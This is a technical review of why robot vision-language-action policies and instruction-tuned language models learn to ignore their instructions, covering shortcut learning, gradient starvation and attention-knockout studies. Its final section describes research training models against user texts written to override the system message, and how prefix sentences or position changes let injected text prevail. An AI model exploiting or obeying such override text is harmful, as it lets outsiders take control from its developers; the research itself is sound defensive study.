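The same comparison can be made on recordings of real driving, without a car to control. *Language2Drive* compares the paths that four systems planned under opposite instructions. The reference paths for the two instructions were 3.96 metres apart on average, while the planned paths were only 0.18 to 0.36 metres apart. The systems didn't have to carry out these plans, so errors in steering or braking can't explain why the planned paths were so similar.

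A large difference between paths doesn't show that a car is following instructions. On the reconstructed roads, Impromptu-VLA's paths were typically 3.07 metres apart, farther than any other system's. But it both avoided collisions and stayed on the road in only 30% of runs, and it completed no instructions, so unstable driving may explain much of the difference.

Chen and colleagues conclude that failures after a switch reflect poor steerability rather than a lack of skill, because the policies succeed more than 90% of the time on the individual tasks. But a high success rate shows only that the policy can do a task from the states that normally occur during that task. If the instruction changes to opening a drawer while the arm is holding a bottle, the arm may first have to put the bottle down, which no demonstration of opening the drawer includes.

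Their definitions don't separate the two explanations either. They call a state steerable if the policy is likely to complete the new task when it starts there with the new instruction. But they also use this probability to define whether the policy can do the new task from that state. A policy can therefore score low on steerability because it ignores the instruction, because it lacks the skill, or both.

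In some cases, lack of skill is still an implausible explanation for failure. After further training on four kitchen tasks, π0.5 put a bowl on a shelf in every trial when that was its first instruction. It never succeeded when the instruction came as the arm was about to close an oven door, before it had grasped anything. When told to switch from the shelf to the sink with the bowl already in its gripper, it succeeded in 80% of trials. This switch was probably easier because both tasks start with picking up the bowl.

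The information estimate can help separate the two explanations because it doesn't depend on whether the policy succeeds. If two feasible instructions call for different movements in the same state, and the policy plans nearly the same movements for both, it is ignoring its instruction in that state, however skilled it is. If its planned movements change a great deal but it still fails at the new task, it has responded to the words, and the failure is more likely due to a lack of skill or a misreading of the instruction.

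## Why do some networks follow the scene when others trained on the same data do not?

When every training scene comes with a single instruction, the recordings alone can't explain why one network follows the instruction and another follows the scene. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot policies on the same two tasks and gave each task its own camera viewpoint. They then asked for one task from the other task's viewpoint. π0 attempted the task that belonged to the viewpoint in 99% of these trials, while SmolVLA, a much smaller VLA, never did.

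Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss. Xu and colleagues assume that whenever the part of a VLA that produces actions starts from random weights, gradient descent favours the vision-only policy because it is simpler. But if simplicity were the only factor, every network that starts this way would have the same outcome. To explain why the outcomes differ, we need to know what makes one cue easier to learn than another.

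### Why the stronger cue wins

*SCAP* (Lin, Lyu et al., 2026) reduces the problem to two weights, $a$ and $d$. Suppose the right action is +1 for the mug and −1 for the bowl. The instruction cue $D$ always equals the right action, and a visual cue $Z$ also equals it in training. The policy outputs $aZ + dD$, so its squared error on the training data is proportional to $(a+d-1)^2$.

The error is zero whenever $a + d = 1$. A policy that only uses the instruction ($a=0$, $d=1$) fits perfectly, and so does one that only uses the scene ($a=1$, $d=0$), along with every mixture of the two. Which one training reaches depends on how fast $a$ and $d$ grow. If the visual signal is κ times as strong as the instruction signal, its weight receives a gradient κ times as large, and each change in that weight also moves the output κ times as far. So $a$ grows $g = \kappa^2$ times as fast as $d$. If both start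 at zero, they stop at

$$a = \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad d = \frac{1}{g+1}$$

If the visual signal is twice as strong, $g$ is 4, and the policy ends up with $a = 0.8$ and $d = 0.2$. It makes no errors in training. But if someone asks for the bowl at the mug's table, it outputs 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is much closer to the mug than to the bowl.

The result also depends on the starting values of $d$ and $a$, because $gd - a$ stays constant during this training. A policy that starts with $d = 0.5$ and $a = 0$ ends with $d = 0.6$ and $a = 0.4$. In the same test it outputs −0.2, on the bowl's side. Two networks can therefore train on the same recordings, both reach zero error, and respond to the same counterfactual instruction in opposite ways.

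Xing and colleagues use a similar linear model to explain why some cues are stronger than others. At the start of training, the gradient on each input is proportional to its covariance with the action, so an input's weight grows faster at first if its values lie further apart. In Open X-Embodiment, images from different datasets lie further apart than their instructions do, although this comparison is rough because they measured image and text distances with different pretrained networks. In their simulated experiments, moving the two groups of camera viewpoints closer together weakened the shortcut, as the linear model predicts, but closer viewpoints are also harder to tell apart.

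The distances that matter for a VLA are measured on the features its pretrained layers compute from images and sentences. κ therefore depends on the network as well as the recordings, so two VLAs could learn different policies from the same data.

### How one cue starves another

Under log loss, a cue the network learns quickly slows the learning of other cues. Each recording contributes a gradient proportional to the probability the network still gives to the wrong answer, so recordings it already gets right contribute almost nothing. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation.

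A policy that chooses between the mug and the bowl shows the effect. Let the probability of the right object be $1/(1+e^{-m})$, with

$$m = 3w_s + w_c$$

where $w_s$ is the weight on the scene and $w_c$ the weight on the instruction. Both cues always point to the right object in training, and the scene cue is three times as strong. The gradient that pushes $w_c$ up is the probability of choosing the wrong object, and the one on $w_s$ is three times that. Starting from zero, and measuring training time in units of the learning rate, we get:

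| Training time | Upward push on the instruction weight | Instruction weight | Instruction weight if there were no scene cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.102 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

At time 100, the policy chooses the right object in training 99.9% of the time. If someone asks for the bowl at the mug's table, it chooses the bowl only 0.4% of the time. Without the scene cue, the same amount of training would have taught it to follow the instruction 99% of the time. The scene cue prevented this by removing the errors from which the network would have learned to follow the instruction.

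Recordings that contradict the scene still produce a gradient. If 1% of the recordings came with the other instruction, they would push the instruction weight up by about 0.010 at time 10, roughly as much as all the other recordings together. This push is small compared with the initial 0.5, but it doesn't fade until the policy starts to get those recordings right.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) proves more generally that strengthening the stronger of two coupled features lowers a trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof applies to very wide networks that sort examples into two classes. In the paper's example with points in a plane, a slight shift made it just possible to separate the classes by horizontal position, and the network then ignored vertical position. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser made no difference.

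### How far the evidence extends to policies

Most of the direct evidence comes from classifiers. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* describes a network trained on brightened pictures of dogs and darkened pictures of cats, which then classified images by brightness alone. *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* (Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a network with two kinds of input comes to rely on the one it learns from faster and then stops learning from the other.

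They tested this by blocking the information that one half of the network receives from the other half's input, then measuring the relative loss of accuracy. In a network that recognised hand gestures, removing the depth images from the colour half reduced its accuracy by 63%, while removing the colour images from the depth half reduced its accuracy by 1%. The network had reached perfect accuracy in training while making almost no use of colour.

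For VLAs the evidence is less direct, because it measures behaviour and doesn't show that the gradient for language shrank. Lin and colleagues trained the same VLA in several ways, then edited its instructions on four simulated pick-and-place tasks to name a different object or destination. After ordinary training, the VLA still carried out the original task in 32.1% of trials. This fell to 22.8% when its action network had first trained on language without images, and rose to 35.2% when it had first trained on images without language. The two-weight model predicts both changes, since each kind of pretraining lets the network start learning one cue before the other, but it doesn't predict that the version that started with images would also complete the new task more often than the ordinary one (31.1% against 27.3%).

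### The same recordings with different backbones

In most VLAs, a pretrained image-and-text model (the backbone) passes its features to a smaller network (the action expert), which turns them into movements. To test whether the choice of backbone affects the shortcut, Gerigk and colleagues put different backbones into SmolVLA and trained each version on the same recordings.

They took the two tasks from LIBERO's Spatial suite, in which the arm has to pick up a bowl from a particular place. They counted a trial as a shortcut if, when the gripper first closed, it was nearer to the place that went with the viewpoint than to the place in the instruction. With the largest difference between the viewpoints, they found the following averages over three training runs:

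| Policy | Shortcut on crossed pairs | Success on crossed pairs | Success on trained pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0% | 10% | 62% |
| SmolVLA, action expert without pretraining | 17% | 4% | 34% |
| SmolVLA with an older backbone, SmolVLM1 | 45% | 4% | 37% |
| π0 | 99% | 0% | 70% |
| π0.5 | 100% | 0% | 66% |
| MiniVLA | 100% | 0% | 50% |

One further version of SmolVLA used PaliGemma, π0's backbone, and another used Qwen2.5-VL. Both took the shortcut often, and the PaliGemma version was the most susceptible of the SmolVLA variants. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average benchmark scores of the backbones tested, and SmolVLA is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, so neither general ability nor size protected a policy. It is hard to tell from only four backbones what makes a policy resist the shortcut.

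SmolVLA's zero should be interpreted with caution. The policy didn't reach for the wrong place, but it completed only 10% of the crossed tasks, perhaps because it had never seen that bowl position from that viewpoint. Chance also affected the results. The 17% for the version without action pretraining has a standard deviation of 28 points over three runs, which suggests that one run took the shortcut often and the others hardly at all.

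Pretraining the action expert made a much larger difference in a second simulator, RoboTwin. The robot had to put a cube on a mat to its left or right, and in training the background colour indicated the correct mat. On crossed pairs, SmolVLA never followed the background colour, while a version with the same backbone but an action expert that had not been pretrained always did.

Even SmolVLA followed the scene when the visual cue was strong enough. On a real robot, Gerigk and colleagues trained it to put a green cup on the right and a purple cup on the left, and it took no shortcuts when they crossed the colours and instructions. When a blue towel in the background also accompanied the purple cup, it took the shortcut in 27.5% of crossed trials. With the older backbone, the rate rose from 17.5% without the towel to 100% with it. They trained each policy only once, but the backbone seems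 to affect how strong a visual cue has to be before the policy follows it instead of the instruction, which is the role of κ in the two-weight model.

### Where the viewpoint enters

To see how a policy comes to follow the viewpoint, Gerigk and colleagues looked at its action tokens, the internal states from which it produces a movement. They averaged these states in the last layer at the start of each recording, which gave one typical state for each of the two trained pairs. For a crossed pair, let $h$ be the new state, $c_{\text{task}}$ the typical state for the instructed task, and $c_{\text{cue}}$ the typical state for the task that goes with the viewpoint. The action margin is

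$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

The margin is −1 if the state matches the instructed task and +1 if it matches the viewpoint's task. A state a quarter of the way from the instructed task to the viewpoint's task has a margin of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5.

The action margin needs no robot trials, and it predicted the shortcut rate well. Across 21 cases (seven policies at three viewpoint differences each), the two had a Kendall's τ of 0.83, which means that, ties aside, about nine in ten pairs of cases came in the same order on both measures. The cases aren't independent, since each policy appears three times, and all of them involve the same two tasks.

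The margin can also help locate the shortcut inside the network. Tokens in a transformer exchange information through attention, which weights what each token receives from the others. Attention knockout blocks one of these connections. Gerigk and colleagues blocked the action tokens from attending to one source, such as the image or the instruction, at a single layer and recorded how the margin changed. If the margin fell, that source had been biasing the policy towards the viewpoint's task.

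Published results for π0, SmolVLA and the version with the older backbone show that all three networks picked up the viewpoint cue but differed in how their later layers handled it. In all three, reading the image in the early layers pulled the action tokens towards the viewpoint's task. In SmolVLA, reading the instruction in later layers pulled them back. In the policies that took the shortcut, reading the instruction pulled them back only weakly or pushed them further towards the viewpoint's task.

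Gerigk and colleagues also tracked the balance between the two influences during training. $S_L$ is how far the action state moves along the line between the two typical states when only the instruction changes, and $S_V$ is how far it moves when only the viewpoint changes. The language share is

$$\frac{|S_L|}{|S_L| + |S_V|}$$

Ordinary training raised the language share too little or even lowered it. SmolVLA began with a comparatively high share, and for both SmolVLA and π0, pretraining on robot actions raised the starting value. This resembles the head start in the two-weight model, though π0 took the shortcut despite its pretraining. (Task scrubbing, the training method that Gerigk and colleagues propose, aims to raise the share.)

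### Do image tokens win by numbers?

Another possible explanation is that image tokens outnumber text tokens. Most of the VLAs that Zhang and colleagues examined use 256 image tokens per camera, while a typical instruction has about ten words. If action tokens spread their attention widely, most of it would go to image tokens. SmolVLA uses only 64 image tokens per camera, which fits its good results on the crossed viewpoints.

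This remains a hypothesis, since none of these experiments changed the number of image tokens while keeping the rest of the network the same. One result also counts against a simple version of it. Gerigk and colleagues penalized the action tokens' attention to the image during training, which raised the language share above 90% in every policy they evaluated. SmolVLA and the version with the older backbone then took no shortcuts, but π0 still took them in 68% of crossed trials and π0.5 in 79%, so the amount of attention a policy gives to its instruction doesn't determine whether the policy follows it. Image information may still have reached the action tokens in π0 and π0.5 indirectly, through text tokens that had attended to the image.

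### Following the instruction to the wrong place

SmolVLA and π0 reversed order in the test that Zhang and colleagues used to distinguish scene shortcuts from instruction shortcuts. The table below shows where the gripper first closed in their five LIBERO scenes. Each requested object had a new position that didn't match its training recordings, so its old position, its new position and the location of the scene's usual task were all different.

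| Policy | Episodes | Scene's usual place | Requested object's old place | Requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

SmolVLA mostly took the scene shortcut, although it had ignored the viewpoint in the other study. π0, which had followed the viewpoint almost every time, now took the instruction shortcut.

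The training data probably explain part of this. The OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA models in this test had specialised in LIBERO's Object suite, where the scene reveals the task. The π models had learned all four suites, including Goal, where a policy can't succeed without its instruction. Gerigk's π0 learned only two tasks, and the viewpoint always distinguished them. But SmolVLA also appears to have trained on all four suites, so the data don't explain everything. Whether a network follows the scene evidently depends on the combination of network, training data and cue.

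The three π models allow a cleaner comparison because they share the PaliGemma backbone and learned from the same LIBERO recordings. Zhang and colleagues swapped the requested object with another and left the instruction unchanged. π0.5 closed its gripper on the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes, while π0 and π0-FAST never did.

The difference seems to go back to their earlier training on robot data. In π0.5, the tokens for the object's name gave the moved object 6.4 times as much attention as an average part of the image. In π0 and π0-FAST, the figures were 0.8 and 1.2. The same gap existed before the models had trained on LIBERO. PaliGemma, before any robot training, attends to a moved object much as π0.5 does, so the other two appear to have lost this ability during that training.

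π0.5 still went to the object's old place in 121 of the 200 episodes, although its name tokens attended to the new one. Attention shows where a network reads, and it may not act on what it finds there. Zhang and colleagues therefore blocked the two routes by which an instruction can reach π0.5's action tokens. On the image route, image tokens read the instruction and the action tokens then read the image. On the direct route, the action tokens read the instruction themselves.

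| Blocked route | First closes on the moved object | First closes at its old place | Completes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Image route | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct route | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

All figures are out of 200 episodes. (The 29 is lower than the earlier 42 mainly because this count leaves out two tasks in which the object had moved to a place familiar from other tasks. Task completion includes them, which is how it can exceed the number of closes.)

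Blocking the image route eliminated the correct reaches, and blocking the direct route more than doubled them. The same instruction was therefore steering the arm towards the object through the image route and towards the object's old position through the direct route. When everything was in its usual position, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct route blocked. Both routes had led to the same place in training, so the loss did not favor either one.

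Another test supports this interpretation. In a scene where the instruction specified the orange juice, Zhang and colleagues prevented the image tokens from reading any instruction and let the action tokens read one for a different object. The gripper first closed at that object's old place in all 50 episodes, compared with 30 when the action tokens read no instruction.

Blocking attention puts a network in a state that never occurred in training, so some of the failures could be general disruption. Disruption can't explain why blocking the direct route improved performance, and it is unlikely to account for the whole effect of blocking the image route, since π0.5 still reached objects in their usual positions in 213 of 250 episodes with that route blocked. The two routes aren't fully separate, though, because the instruction tokens on the direct route already carry information from the image.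 In π0, blocking either route produced no correct reaches, so there may have been no useful signal for the direct route to override. Both studies of the π models' internals used simulated arms, and Zhang and colleagues blocked routes only in π0 and π0.5. Their method for correcting the failure, pathway-separated guidance, strengthens the image route and suppresses the direct one.

Language can therefore strongly influence a policy's actions while steering them wrongly. The language share and the information estimate of Chen and colleagues can both rate such a policy highly, because they count influence in any direction, including the wrong one. To detect an instruction shortcut, an experimenter has to move the objects as well as change the instruction. If every object is where it was in training, the place learned in training is still the right one.

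## Do language models learn to do without their instructions during training?

Instruction tuning turns a pretrained language model into an assistant by training it to imitate recorded answers. Each answer is paired with an instruction and often with a text to work on. That text can reveal the task, as a robot's camera image can. If every film review in the data comes with a request to say whether it is positive, a model that ignores the request and labels the review has the same loss as one that uses the request.

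Unlike many robot policies, a language model may already have some ability to follow instructions before this training starts, because its pretraining text contains many requests followed by suitable responses. Training on redundant instructions could weaken that ability or leave it unchanged.

### How much the text gives away

A multiple-choice question with listed options hardly needs an instruction. In *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, Lim and Lim (2025) tested 17 instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, with and without the line that told them to pick the correct option and reply with only its label. Removing the line lowered average accuracy by 1.9 percentage points when the options had numbers, 5.7 when they had letters and 10.8 when they had Roman numerals.

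The label style can't change what a model can infer about the task from the question, so the larger drops probably come from the answer format. Lim and Lim gave credit only for the bare label, so a model that wrote out the right option in full scored nothing. So for these questions, the instruction mostly served to specify the answer format. Because the test only deletes the instruction, it doesn't show what the same models would do if asked for a wrong option.

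### The evidence of 2023

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) made the instructions less informative during training. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on 756 English-language tasks, each with a written definition, and tested it on 119 others. One version was trained and tested with the full definitions. Another had simplified definitions, which only listed the permitted labels for classification tasks and were empty for the rest. The two versions scored almost the same, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800.

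Kung and Peng also found that tuning on one example per task raised the share of classification answers that were permitted labels from 27% to 97%, and the share that were correct from 12.8% to 43%. Guessing at random among the permitted labels would get 42.6% right, so nearly all of this early gain could come from learning to answer in the right format. With 200 examples per task, the model got 52% right, so it did eventually learn more than the format.

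They conclude that models may pick up superficial patterns instead of learning to follow instructions. The comparison of definitions supports a narrower conclusion, that the definitions were redundant. Each prompt also contained two worked examples, which can convey most of what a definition would. As with robot policies trained from images alone, one network's success can't show that another ignored its instructions.

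A follow-up test by Kung and Peng avoids this difficulty because it changes the definitions given to a single trained model. The model, the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, had been trained on varied instructions from outside this collection. When simplified definitions replaced the full ones, its accuracy on classification tasks fell from 45.1% to 41.7%. On tasks that required a written answer, its score for overlap with the reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8. Alpaca evidently used the definitions, mostly on tasks where a list of labels couldn't replace them.

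The other early result is that instruction-tuned models were less accurate when instructions were worded in unfamiliar ways. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had graduate students write 319 valid instructions for tasks in two benchmarks, using wordings the models hadn't been trained on. Average accuracy fell from 61.4% to 59.2% for the 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 and from 44.1% to 38.5% for Alpaca. On tasks with several categories, Alpaca's accuracy fell from 32.1% to 16.4%. The gap between familiar and new wordings did not shrink as Flan-T5 grew from 80 million to 11 billion parameters.

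Sun and colleagues then gave the largest Flan-T5 familiar instructions that belonged to a different task with the same kind of output. Averaged over seven datasets, the model did better with these wrong instructions than with correct ones in new words. The scores counted answers to the original task, so a model that followed the wrong instructions should have done badly. Flan-T5 was therefore much more sensitive to the wording of its instructions than to their meaning. The most likely explanation is that it inferred the task from the text and used the familiar wording as a cue for the format.

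One would expect this result if ignoring an instruction's meaning had barely hurt performance in training. But Sun and colleagues tested finished models and didn't vary how much the text revealed, so their result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't establish it.

### What has changed since

Newer models depend less on exact wording, and part of the earlier dependence came from the scoring. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT and Gemini models, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the apparent sensitivity came from scoring methods that compared the probabilities of fixed answers or required an exact match. These methods often marked correct answers wrong because they used a synonym. The same objection applies to Lim and Lim's strict scoring.

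*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) takes a less favourable view. Its review of earlier work concludes that ordinary instruction tuning raises average performance but does little to reduce sensitivity to prompts. It cites Llama-2-70B-chat, whose scores with its best and worst prompts differed by 45 points. That model dates from 2023, and the claim about unfamiliar wordings appears to rest on the study by Sun and colleagues itself. The two views may therefore describe different generations of models.

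Robustness to rewording isn't evidence that a model follows instructions. A better test is to ask the model to choose a wrong option on purpose. Farajidizaji and Raina found that the larger models they tested did far better at this than the smallest.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes response tuning, in which a pretrained model trains only on good answers, without the requests that prompted them. The objective rewards the model for writing like an assistant, whatever the request, but the resulting model still follows instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) uses the same method to find out how much of this ability comes from pretraining.

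Tuning therefore doesn't have to reward a model for using its instructions if pretraining has already taught it to use them. This limits what the loss gap can predict, because the gap measures what a dataset rewards, and a model can keep an ability that the dataset doesn't reward.

But an absent instruction differs from a redundant one, because training can't directly adjust how the network responds to an instruction that is missing. When the instruction is present but another cue predicts the answer better, training can shift the network towards that cue. The clearest evidence that this happens in language models comes from studies of supplied context, such as a document that the model should use to answer a question.

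### Losing track of supplied text

*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested how well eight pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions could retrieve a sentence hidden in a long, irrelevant text. Most models made more errors after tuning, but only when the prompt contained the chat template, the markers that separate the user's words from the assistant's. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recalled 95.8% of the key words without the template and 92.1% with it.

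With the template in place, the models also paid less attention to the user's words. Wang and colleagues suspected that they had learned this from training examples they could answer from memory. To find the examples that did depend on the user's text, they gave each response a score:

$$s(Y_m) = \frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y \in Y_m}\; \max_{h}\; \sum_{x \in X_1 \cup \dots \cup X_m} \mathrm{Att}_h(y, x)$$

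Here $Y_m$ is the assistant's $m$-th response, $X_1$ to $X_m$ are the user's messages so far, and $\mathrm{Att}_h(y,x)$ is the attention from token $y$ to token $x$ in attention head $h$. For each response token, the formula adds up the attention to the user's messages in each head and keeps the largest total. It then averages these totals over the response, so a three-token response with totals of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 scores 0.7. The attention values come from one middle layer of a small, already tuned model.

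Few examples in three widely used tuning datasets scored highly. With the threshold at 0.6, only 10% of the instructions in ShareGPT, 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM counted as context-dependent. At 0.8, the shares were 4%, 11% and 6%.

These shares are rough, partly because attention is an imperfect guide to what a network acts on. The score also can't separate the instruction from the text that comes with it, because both are the user's words. In a long answer, the model can predict later words from earlier ones, much as a policy can infer the request from an arm already halfway to the mug. A long answer could therefore have a low score even if its opening depended entirely on the user's words.

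The remedy is to mark the dependent examples. Wang and colleagues added a special token to every instruction that scored above 0.6, tuned the model on the whole dataset, and added the same token to every prompt at test time. They tried this with three models and three datasets:

| Model and tuning data | Hidden sentence, ordinary tuning | Hidden sentence, with marker | General quality, ordinary tuning | General quality, with marker |
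|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ShareGPT | 33.8% | 70.1% | 6.49 | 5.74 |
| Llama-2-7B, UltraChat | 98.5% | 97.3% | 5.71 | 5.81 |
| Llama-2-7B, WizardLM | 73.8% | 92.5% | 5.78 | 6.23 |
| Llama-3-8B, ShareGPT | 89.6% | 94.0% | 7.44 | 7.16 |

On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the marker raised scores in all nine combinations, by 0.2 to 2.9 points. The largest gain in the table came with the largest loss of general quality, which GPT-4 rated from answers to a mixed set of requests. Wang and colleagues warn that the marker can also pick up other features of the examples it labels, especially when those examples are few and unlike the rest.

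The marker leaves the examples otherwise unchanged, so the context is still redundant in most of them. But because the marker identifies each example's kind, the network can learn to rely on the context in one kind without the other kind weakening that reliance. After training, the user has to supply this information.

### Why reliance on context rises and then falls

The decline can begin partway through tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) repeatedly tested models during tuning with documents that contradicted what the models had learned in pretraining. On questions about invented world events, Llama-2-7B gave the document's answer about 40% of the time before tuning and almost 90% early in tuning. That share then fell, while scores on standard benchmarks kept improving. The same rise and fall occurred with two other model families and two other tuning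 datasets.

Goyal and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations by filtering the data. When they removed examples that mentioned countries or capitals, the model still drifted back towards answering questions about capitals from memory. Keeping only the examples that came with a context didn't stop the drift either. It almost stopped when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could predict most easily without the context.

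Their explanation uses a transformer with one layer and one attention head. The input has three tokens, a context $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as Bangkok, Thailand and capital. The scores for the possible answers are a weighted sum of what each token contributes:

$$z = \sigma_c\, v(c) + \sigma_s\, v(s) + \sigma_r\, v(r)$$

where the weights $\sigma$ are the attention paid to each token. In context-critical examples, the subject says nothing about the answer because the model hasn't learned the fact. In the others, the model has memorised the fact, and the subject predicts the answer even better than the context does.

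At first the context-critical examples have a high loss, so they dominate the gradient and push attention towards the context. Once the model gets them right, their gradient shrinks. The examples with memorised facts then have the larger gradient, and they push attention back to the subject because it is the better predictor for these examples.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows the turn. Suppose half the examples are memorised, and the model divides its attention between context and subject, with a share $a$ on the context. At full attention, the context adds 4 to the log-odds of the right answer, a memorised subject adds 12 and an unfamiliar subject adds 0. The log-odds are then $4a$ for unfamiliar facts and $4a + 12(1-a)$ for memorised ones. Under log loss, the pushes on $a$ are:

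| Attention on the context | Push from unfamiliar facts | Push from memorised facts | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.477 | −0.003 | +0.474 |
| 0.9 | +0.106 | −0.065 | +0.041 |
| 1.0 | +0.072 | −0.144 | −0.072 |

If $a$ were the only quantity that changed and training took very small steps, attention would settle at about 0.94. For it to rise and then fall, a step has to overshoot or something else has to change. Goyal and colleagues prove that the push reverses after one step at a suitable learning rate. They also prove that when training can adjust what each token contributes, the subject of an unfamiliar fact starts to predict its answer. Unfamiliar facts gradually become memorised, which could produce a slow decline like the one in real models.

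This result fits the loss-gap account well in one respect. The filter that worked removes roughly those examples where omitting the context raises the loss least, although it uses only the loss without the context, not the difference between the losses with and without it. But the full datasets also contain examples that need the context, so a model that always ignored it would have a higher loss. The models come to rely on the context too little when it conflicts with memory. Ordinary tuning data seldom contain such conflicts, so they do little to determine how a model handles them, just as they do little to determine how it handles a request that never occurs with a given scene.

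Adding training documents that conflict with the model's memory helped only when the conflicts resembled those in the test. Goyal and colleagues added documents with swapped names to the Alpaca data, equal to 10% of its size. The model then followed altered biographies more often, but its accuracy on SQuAD, where documents agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports larger gains from a method that detects and marks statements that conflict with the model's memory, then penalises the model in training when it attends too little to them. Llama-3.1-8B's share of exact answers rose from 49.0% to 91.7% on one set of questions with altered facts, and from 46.0% to 53.3% on SQuAD.

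### How far supplied context resembles an instruction

If a model is asked for the capital of France and answers "Paris" despite a document that names Lyon, it has followed the user's instruction but ignored part of the observation. It relies on knowledge stored in its weights instead of the observation, whereas a robot that ignores its instruction relies on the observation instead. The studies by Wang, Bai and colleagues and by Goyal and colleagues therefore support the general mechanism, in which an input loses influence when something else predicts the answer, but they are not evidence that tuned models ignore requests.

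One of Goyal's tests comes closer because the request itself conflicts with habit. The model must finish a well-known saying with an unusual word, such as ending "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Llama-2-7B's compliance rose from 40% before tuning to a peak of 70%, then fell as tuning continued. Adding the documents with swapped names did not improve results on this test, so a remedy for ignored context may not work for ignored requests.

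Training with relevant context can also make models rely less on what they have memorized. Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions. Every question came with eight documents, of which none, four or all eight were from the question's own field. Models trained with more relevant documents did better at test time when given helpful documents, but worse when given misleading documents or none. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, likewise found that models stored and used less knowledge of their own when they were trained with context.

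This experiment varies how much the input reveals while holding the number of documents constant, which most of the earlier studies don't do. Relevant context made these models depend on context more, which seems to contradict Goyal's result. The two results are consistent if models learn to rely on whichever source predicts the training answers more easily. That would be memory for the facts Goyal's models had already memorised, and the documents when relevant ones are supplied with hard exam questions.

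Uzunoglu and colleagues also proved that a longer context can never raise the minimum amount of information about the task that the weights must store to reach a given loss. Like the bound for vision-only policies, this result shows what is possible in training but doesn't predict what will happen. In their experiments with small models on artificial tasks, models given more worked examples in the prompt came to depend on those examples for simple operations on bits and strings, but not for arithmetic modulo 10, and hardly for a substitution cipher. Although the models could use the examples in all four tasks, the dependence grew only in the two where more examples also reduced the average size of the gradient. The researchers interpret this reduction as a sign of an easier solution.

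### Recognising the instruction by its type or place

In a chat assistant, the developer's instruction is usually in a system message, and the text to work on may be in the user's message. That text can contain requests of its own, so the model has to know which words are the instruction. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, studied how models learn this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,300 examples in which the system message set a task and the user's text could be mistaken for a request. For instance, the task might be to say whether a question calls for a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical answer, and the text might ask what would happen if humans lived forever. The model should classify the question as "hypothetical" rather than answer it.

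The researchers then tested the model on a different task, with user texts written to override the system message. The model resisted far better than before, but when the researchers swapped the contents of the two messages, its responses stayed largely the same. It was treating certain types of task, such as checking grammar, as the instruction wherever they appeared, which was not what the researchers had intended it to learn.

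Of all the results on language models here, this one matches the loss-gap account most closely. In the training data, the type of task always agreed with the message it came from, so a model could disregard the message boundaries at no cost. Wang and colleagues removed that agreement by adding examples with the contents swapped, in which the right response again followed the system message. The same two pieces of text could now call for different responses, as a fork in the road does for a driver. On four sets of overriding texts, the share of correct responses was:

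| Test set | Before training | Original examples | Swapped examples added | Original examples with position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 94% | 85% |
| B | 0% | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| C | 4% | 33% | 96% | 62% |
| D | 4% | 33% | 72% | 37% |

The swapped examples left another shortcut in place. The instruction had always stood at the very beginning of the prompt, and when a few harmless general sentences came before it, the model often followed the user's text instead. The same sentences did much less damage after the instruction. Wang and colleagues obtained a similar failure by inserting blank tokens, and again by changing only the position numbers that tell the network where each token stands. Closeness to the start had thus become the cue. In both failures the model still responds to an instruction, but to the wrong one, so this is a mistake about which words govern and not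 indifference to words. (Which instruction should prevail when several are legitimate is a separate problem.)

Training with extra sentences before the instruction reduced this failure too, but Wang and colleagues expected each repair of this kind to leave another shortcut. They preferred to make the boundary between the system and user messages easier to detect, by adding a fixed gap between their position numbers. If the last system token has position 7 and the gap is 512, the first user token has position 520 instead of 8. The order within each message stays the same.

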